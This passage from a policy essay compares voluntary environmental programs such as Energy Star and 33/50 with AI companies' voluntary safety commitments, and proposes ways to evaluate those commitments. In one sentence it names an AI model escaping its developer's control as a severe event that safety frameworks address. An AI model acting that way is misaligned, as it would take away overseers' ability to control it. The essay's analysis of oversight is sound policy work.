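The requirements for the Energy Star label and the Department of Energy's minimum standards, which every new product must meet, can tighten in turn. As sales of labeled models grow, the technology becomes cheaper and more familiar. The department can then raise the minimum to the label's level, because manufacturers have shown they can meet it. EPA then raises the label's level, and the process repeats.

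Clothes washers fit this pattern well. For years, both the Energy Star label and the federal minimum standard used the modified energy factor, which is the volume of laundry a machine can hold divided by the kilowatt-hours used to wash and dry a load. A higher number means a more efficient machine.

| Modified energy factor | Label required it from | Federal minimum reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 2001 | 2007 |
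| 1.72 | 2007 | 2015, for top-loading machines |
| 2.0 | 2011 | 2018, for top-loading machines |

The minimum standard reached each Energy Star level six to eight years after the label required it. (The 2015 and 2018 standards use a newer measure, so their levels are converted to the old one here.) The minimum for front-loading machines rose faster. In 2015 it was equivalent to 2.2, higher than the label had required in 2011.

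In 2014 the Department of Energy similarly lowered the federal limit on energy use for most refrigerators by about 20 to 25 percent, roughly to the level the Energy Star label had required in 2008. EPA then required labeled models to use at least 10 percent less energy than the new limit allowed.

The Energy Star label probably helped raise federal standards, since it is easier to argue that a standard is affordable when many products in the shops already meet it. But the matching numbers do not prove that the label caused the increase. Federal law requires the Department of Energy to review its standards regularly and choose the most efficient level that is technically possible and economically justified, so the department might have chosen the same levels without Energy Star. Manufacturers and efficiency advocates also negotiated the washer standards together, though they knew about the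 label at the time.

Federal efficiency minimums can lag well behind Energy Star requirements, as they have for gas furnaces. Energy Star has required furnaces to be at least 90 percent efficient since the 1990s, meaning that 90 percent of the fuel's energy becomes useful heat. Energy Star (2025) lists the requirements then in force as 95 percent in the northern United States and 90 percent in the South. The federal minimum was 78 percent from 1992 and rose only to 80 percent in 2015. The Department of Energy had tried to set a 90 percent minimum for northern states, but abandoned it after natural gas utilities sued. In 2023 it adopted a national minimum of 95 percent, to apply from December 2028.

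The technology explains much of the difference. A furnace above 90 percent efficiency usually needs a different kind of vent from an older furnace, and that vent can be expensive to install in an existing house. Years of labeled sales could make the furnace cheaper without making the vent cheaper to install. The label therefore works best as preparation for a binding standard when the main obstacle is the product's cost or novelty.

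Light bulbs became so efficient that EPA no longer saw a need for the Energy Star label on them. It ended most lighting specifications on December 31, 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. By then, federal rules had ended the sale of most bulbs that produced fewer than 45 lumens per watt, a minimum that ordinary incandescent bulbs could not meet.

The future of federal appliance standards is uncertain. In June 2026, the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced a proposal to end appliance requirements that the department says raise costs and limit choice. *DOE proposes updates to process rule for energy efficiency standards* (Tamborrino, 2026) reports that the department also wants to bring back a first-term Trump rule on how it sets standards. Manufacturers like the idea of a more predictable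 process but do not want it to apply to standards the department has already finalized, according to *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* (Walton, 2026).

EPA has not worked on updating Energy Star specifications since early 2025. It normally reviews a specification once labeled products reach about half of sales, or about 35 percent for longer-lived products such as home appliances. Without updates, ordinary models will gradually qualify, and the label will give manufacturers less reason to improve them.

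### Building laws that depend on Energy Star

Cities and states have turned part of Energy Star into a legal requirement. EPA created Portfolio Manager, an online tool for scoring buildings, for voluntary use. A 2009 New York City law requires owners of large buildings to enter their energy and water use in the tool each year, and the city publishes the results. California has had a similar law since 2015 for most commercial and apartment buildings over 50,000 square feet.

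Washington, D.C., went further and used Energy Star scores to set minimum standards for buildings. Under a 2018 law, the city sets a minimum for each type of building. If Energy Star scores that type, the minimum must be at least the local median score. The first minimum for offices was 71, four points below the 75 needed for the label. Owners must improve buildings that fall short or pay a penalty. Because the law uses the median, about half of the buildings of each type could start out below the minimum.

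These laws also give cities data on inefficient buildings whose owners would never have sought a label. Owners now use Portfolio Manager for nearly 25 percent of US commercial building space, according to *ENERGY STAR at the Crossroads* (Reott, 2026), a post by an efficiency advocacy group. That figure includes voluntary use.

But the laws also depend on Portfolio Manager, which the cities do not control. If the federal government shut it down, the requirements would still apply, and each city would have to find another way to collect the data and calculate the scores. Owners with buildings in several cities might then have to use several systems. The Building Owners and Managers Association, whose members have to comply with these laws, wants uninterrupted access to the tool during the move to the Department of Energy (BOMA (2026)).

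### The attempt to end Energy Star

Congress wrote Energy Star into law in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, 13 years after EPA started it. The law places the program in both EPA and the Department of Energy and requires them to promote the label, protect its integrity and regularly update the product criteria. It leaves the agencies to divide the work by agreement.

In 2025 EPA planned to eliminate Energy Star, and the administration's fiscal 2026 budget request proposed to end funding for the EPA division that ran it. Industry groups objected, and Congress responded by requiring EPA to spend at least $33,024,000 on the program that fiscal year. Lawmakers had never before set a mandatory annual amount for Energy Star, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The amount was slightly more than the $32.1 million EPA received for the program in 2024 but well below the $44.2 million it received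 in 2015.

On March 3, 2026, weeks after Congress funded Energy Star, EPA and the Department of Energy (DOE) agreed that DOE would take over the program. The *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR® Program* (2026) lasts ten years, but it is not legally binding and either agency can leave with a year's notice. It gave the agencies 90 days to settle a transition plan. They released the plan on August 28, almost three months late, and expect to complete the transfer by July 2027.

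The move has practical advantages because the Department of Energy already develops many of the test procedures that Energy Star uses and administers the minimum standards for many of the same products. The home appliance manufacturers' association supports the change for this reason. But Congress gave the 2026 money to EPA, and the agreement does not settle how much of it will go to the department. Both agencies have also lost staff, and the Energy Star team lost many of its longest-serving members in 2025.

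Congress therefore saved the program, but the quality of its work may still decline. EPA has not updated the specifications since early 2025, even though the 2005 law requires regular updates. Buyers still see the same label in shops, so they may not notice if it gradually becomes a weaker sign of efficiency.

### Which programs have lasted?

How long a program lasts seems to depend more on its legal basis and how many people rely on it than on whether it is voluntary or mandatory. Neither type has consistently lasted longer.

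| | Type | Legal basis | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Leaders | Voluntary | EPA's own decision | Closed in 2011 |
| Energy Star | Voluntary | Act of Congress, 2005 | Running, but moving to the Department of Energy |
| Greenhouse gas reporting | Mandatory | EPA rule ordered by Congress | In force, with 2025 reports postponed and repeal proposed |
| Vehicle greenhouse gas limits | Mandatory | EPA rule based on the 2009 finding | Repealed, with lawsuits pending |
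| Power plant greenhouse gas limits | Mandatory | EPA rule | Mostly repealed |
| Appliance standards | Mandatory | Act of Congress and Department of Energy rules | In force, with changes proposed |

A voluntary program with no law behind it is easier to end than a binding rule. EPA closed Climate Leaders with a letter, while repealing the endangerment finding took about 13 months and a public comment period, and a court case over the repeal is still going on. A binding rule can be useful even if a later government repeals it, because companies may have to comply in the meantime. This benefit is small for a rule with distant deadlines, such as the 2024 power plant limits.

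An act of Congress offers more protection because an agency cannot repeal it. Federal law also generally forbids the Department of Energy to weaken an appliance standard it has already set. The administration tried to end Energy Star, but because of the program's 2005 law, it could not formally abolish the program alone.

Energy Star also had far more supporters than Climate Leaders. It has more than 15,000 partners, and nearly 90 percent of American households recognize the label, according to Reott. Manufacturers use it to sell products, utilities use it to decide who gets rebates, and cities use its building data to enforce their laws. Climate Leaders had fewer than 300 members when EPA announced its closure, and EPA closed it despite their anger. This comparison cannot show how much this support, as opposed to the 2005 law, helped Energy Star survive, especially since the program's popularity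 helped get the law passed.

A program can also remain law without doing much. The reporting rule is still in force, but companies have not had to submit their 2025 data. Appliance standards depend on enforcement, and there was little public sign of it for 14 months after Trump returned to office, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover and Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift*. Then, on the day it agreed to take over Energy Star, the Department of Energy sued an air conditioner company to collect a penalty the Biden administration had imposed on it for failing to test and certify its products.

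## What does this record tell us about voluntary AI commitments?

The environmental record shows how to judge AI companies' promises, but it is little evidence of how well those promises will work. Researchers could test whether 33/50 worked because thousands of plants had to report a measurable quantity whether or not their owners had joined. AI companies' promises are harder to test because there are few leading developers, most have made similar promises, and there is no agreed measure of the risk they promise to reduce.

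### Earlier comparisons

Legal scholars have looked to voluntary environmental programs for ways to oversee new technologies, mainly as a stopgap until regulators have a workable rule. Von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code* applies the chemical industry's experience to AI. The industry's Responsible Care program started with weak requirements and tightened them later. Von Knebel thinks AI standards could do the same, but warns that weak ones could create a false sense of security.

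The chemical industry's slow pace weakens this argument. Responsible Care ran for 17 years before compulsory outside audits began, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time.

Von Knebel has better evidence that a voluntary code can prepare for a binding rule. The association's security code ranked plants by risk and required "security vulnerability assessments," and the federal security rules of 2007 did both and used the same name for the assessments. But senators had proposed mandatory assessments before the association adopted its code. The government also took most of its list of chemicals from EPA's accident rule and relied on its own inspectors. So the code may have supplied some of the rules' details but not the main idea.

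Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that starting with voluntary commitments lets governments see which practices work before requiring them, as they did in aviation. Voluntary practices can also influence negligence cases, because courts often consider what similar companies do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that US courts look for reasonable practice, not merely common practice, so voluntary AI standards could carry legal weight without a new law.

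A weak code could also do harm by shielding companies from liability. King and Lenox pointed out that a heavy polluter could defend itself after an accident by showing that it had followed accepted industry practice. A careless AI developer might use a lenient code in the same way, though a court could reject that defense if it judged the developer by what was reasonable rather than by industry practice.

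The main argument against relying on promises is that companies can drop them. Wildeford's example is Google, which said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed that commitment in early 2025. Competition makes this more likely. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that companies may spend too little on safety because they could lose their lead by taking extra precautions. Each company might want everyone to take more care but not want to do so alone. Askell and her coauthors acknowledge that the problem is smaller if being first brings little advantage.

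### What AI companies have promised

In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have experts try to make their models misbehave, to protect the files that contain a trained model, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that say which capabilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Each company writes its own framework, much as each 33/50 member chose its own target. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 companies that had signed by November 2025 had not published one. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first versions in 2023, so the summit cannot have caused those.

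The Paris Call of November 9, 2026 is a recent example of voluntary AI commitments. Developers that signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to put in place ways of shutting models down. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The text sets no deadlines. The French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

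Even the list of members was changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies and was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, published a day later, listed nine governments and nine companies. Neither list included Google or Meta.

### Have companies kept their promises?

The best study of this question is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

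| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 53% |
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13% |

OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent. Companies did especially badly on protecting their model files, averaging 17 percent according to the study's abstract and 23 percent according to its results section. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scored zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

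Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, but several did not make models that produce either. Every company got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to the same government-run consortium. Other scores may be too low, since a company could have good security and keep the details secret.

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had any effect. Suppose company A already followed 24 of the 30 practices when it signed, and company B followed 6. Eighteen months later, A still follows 24 and B follows 15. A scores 80 percent and B 50 percent, but only B has changed, and it might have changed without signing.

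Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed their behavior. The researchers also suspect that the first seven companies scored higher because their existing practices fit the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

Companies can also make a commitment easier to keep by weakening it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. About 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate, and later dropped the number and the dates. The new versions also added 173 commitments, so changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment made up a little under half of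 the total.

The accounts that some companies published of their revisions did not clearly identify 64 percent of the changes, and they missed weakenings more often than improvements. Language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the documents independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

When a company dropped its 33/50 pledge, its plants still had to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released. There is no such independent measure of whether an AI company follows its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them.

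### How the two fields differ

| | Toxic chemical programs | AI commitments in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Pounds released; serious accidents | No agreed measure of severe risk |
| Data required by law | TRI reports from members and non-members | Frameworks and some incident reports in California and the EU |
| Non-members | About 6,200 companies declined to join 33/50 | Few, and often unlike the members |
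| Outside checks | None for 33/50 beyond the TRI; audits for Responsible Care from 2005 | Voluntary testing by outsiders at some companies |
| Regulatory threat | Congress had listed all 17 chemicals for regulation | Some binding rules in California and the EU; uncertain elsewhere |
| Number of firms | 1,294 members of 33/50 | Twelve developers with published frameworks |
| Speed of change | Plants use the same equipment for years | Developers replace their leading models within months |

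The most serious difference is that AI commitments lack a measurable outcome. A plant that releases a pound less toluene has reduced its pollution by a pound. Researchers can test how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but nobody knows how much a better result reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

Regulators have started to require some of what companies once volunteered. According to Zhu, a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a framework, and to publish any significant change within 30 days with a justification. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to send each update to regulators within five business days. Both build on a type of document that companies developed voluntarily, which is some evidence that the voluntary commitments helped lead to the rules. But without the voluntary frameworks, legislators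 might have passed similar rules anyway, or required limits on dangerous models instead of documents about them.

The AI industry also has an association, the Frontier Model Forum, that could do some of what the chemical association did. Every major developer except xAI belongs to it, according to Lawfare, but it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Lawfare proposes giving it all three, on the model of the US body that regulates stockbrokers. A regulator could act on the findings of the nuclear industry's institute, which gave the institute a similar advantage over the chemical association.

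### Steady harm and rare disasters

Some of the harm from AI resembles routine pollution. Every day, people make fake sexual images with models and receive false medical advice from them, so researchers could count these failures before and after a company makes a promise. The 33/50 findings are the most relevant to these harms, and they suggest that promises can lead to moderate improvements when outsiders have good data.

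Safety frameworks mostly deal with rarer and more severe events, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. The studies of accidents under Responsible Care are closer to this problem, but they covered 304 accidents at nearly 3,000 plants. Waiting for that many AI disasters before evaluating safety frameworks would be unacceptable.

A few years without a severe accident would be weak evidence that voluntary AI commitments work, because that could well happen even if they had no effect. Suppose each of 12 developers has a 2 percent chance of a severe accident each year, and commitments cut this to 1 percent. The chance that all 12 get through five years without an accident would be 30 percent without the commitments and 55 percent with them.

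An average improvement is also less reassuring when a single failure could harm everyone. If most large polluters cut their releases, total pollution falls even if a few firms do nothing. But suppose 11 AI developers each cut their annual chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, while a twelfth stays at 5 percent. The combined annual risk falls from about 15 percent to about 10 percent, and the twelfth developer accounts for nearly half of what remains.

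Chemical companies also had a stronger reason to prevent accidents than AI developers do, because an explosion can destroy the owner's plant. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the damage falls on people other than the developer. Askell and colleagues argue that companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm unless the law makes them pay for it.

### Why a dozen firms are too few

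Suppose researchers had a good measure of safety, scored from 0 to 100, and signing a commitment raised a company's score by 10 points. Suppose also that companies' scores changed over two years for reasons unrelated to any commitment, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows how precisely researchers could estimate the effect of signing by comparing companies that signed with companies that didn't.

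| Members | Non-members | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | ±47 points |
| 6 | 6 | ±26 points |
| 600 | 600 | ±2 points |

With 11 members and one non-member, researchers could not distinguish the true effect of 10 points from chance variation. Even if the non-member improved least, that would happen by chance one time in 12. Researchers would need about 63 companies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If all 12 companies signed, they would have no comparison group.

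These figures are also optimistic because they are calculated as if companies had been assigned to the groups at random. The one company that refuses to sign probably differs from the rest in other ways, so the comparison would be biased as well as imprecise.

Zhu's study had this problem with real data. Companies' accounts left 60 percent of changes unclear in three revisions completed before California's law took effect, and 67 percent in five completed afterward. Zhu rightly concludes that eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had, though the increase could mean that it did not help.

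### An evaluation that could work

One way to create a comparison group is to have companies start at different times. Suppose 12 developers agree to let outside experts test each new model before release. An organizer picks six by lot to start immediately, and the other six start a year later. Independent testers run the same confidential tests on all 12 companies' models throughout, so the second group serves as a comparison for the first year.

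There are 924 ways to divide 12 companies into two groups of six. If the companies that started first improved much more than the rest, researchers could show that few of the other divisions would have produced such a large gap. They could still miss a modest effect. Delaying the second group would be hard to justify for a precaution already known to work, but it would be reasonable if there were too few qualified testers to start with every company at once.

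Researchers could learn more by comparing practices within each company, much as they can compare the chemicals 33/50 targeted with those it left out. Governments and companies could list 40 useful safety practices and randomly choose 20 for a public commitment. Outside assessors would record which of the 40 each company followed before the announcement and two years after it.

| | Before | Two years later | Change |
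|---|---|---|---|
| Promised practices | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Other practices | 40% | 55% | +15 points |

In this invented result, the promise accounts for 15 of the 30 points, and the other 15 reflect changes that were happening anyway. This design works even if every company signs. It also keeps differences between cautious and careless companies from skewing the result, because each company is compared with itself. Choosing at random what to ask for matters because governments otherwise tend to ask for what companies already plan to do. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they also do to attract customers.

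The comparison could still be wrong if the promise affected the other 20 practices. It would overstate the benefit if companies moved staff away from those practices to meet the promise, and understate it if companies got better at safety generally. Hoang and colleagues found possible signs of general improvement in 33/50, where members also cut chemicals that the program did not target.

Scoring 12 companies on 40 practices would give assessors 480 scores, but the scores would not be independent, because companies copy one another and a popular practice may spread to all 12 at once. The study would also need the confidential tests, because the scores would measure what companies did, not whether it made anyone safer. Assessors should keep using the original wording of the promise, even if companies later revise it.

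### Which lessons carry over?

The lessons about evidence apply best to AI because they do not depend on what a company makes. Companies that sign first may already be the most careful, so governments should record what companies are doing before asking for promises, and collect the same data from companies that refuse to sign. Companies in both fields are equally likely to meet a loosely worded target in the cheapest way. Many members of 33/50 treated their waste instead of preventing it, and an AI developer can meet a promise to publish a safety framework by publishing a vague one.

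The lesson about audits also applies fairly well to AI. Responsible Care's auditors checked whether a company had a management system, not how much it polluted, and researchers found no clear benefit. An AI audit that only confirms that a company has a risk committee could fail for the same reason. An audit that tests the models themselves would be more like measuring emissions, so Responsible Care's disappointing results are weak evidence of how well it would work.

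The evidence on the threat of regulation applies only weakly to AI. Companies in both fields have reason to act early if they expect a rule, but even the environmental studies could not establish how much the threat achieved. AI developers also work in several countries with different laws, and their products change faster than most legislatures act.

The evidence on whether promises will delay AI laws is also weak. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that industry-wide promises could weaken support for strict AI laws, and most leading developers have made promises. But the experiments were about environmental programs, and California passed its law after companies had published their frameworks.

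The size of the environmental effects cannot be used to predict the effects of AI commitments. Cuts of about 20 percent in toxic releases, or of a few percent in energy use, depended on the cost of solvents, filters and fuel, which has no bearing on how much a safety promise would reduce the chance that a model helps to start an epidemic.

Governments also can't assume they will have time to correct a weak program. The chemical industry had years of accidents to learn from, most of which harmed a limited number of people. Wildeford cites a 1911 dam collapse in Pennsylvania that killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. If the first severe AI accident were a global catastrophe, a law passed afterward would come too late.
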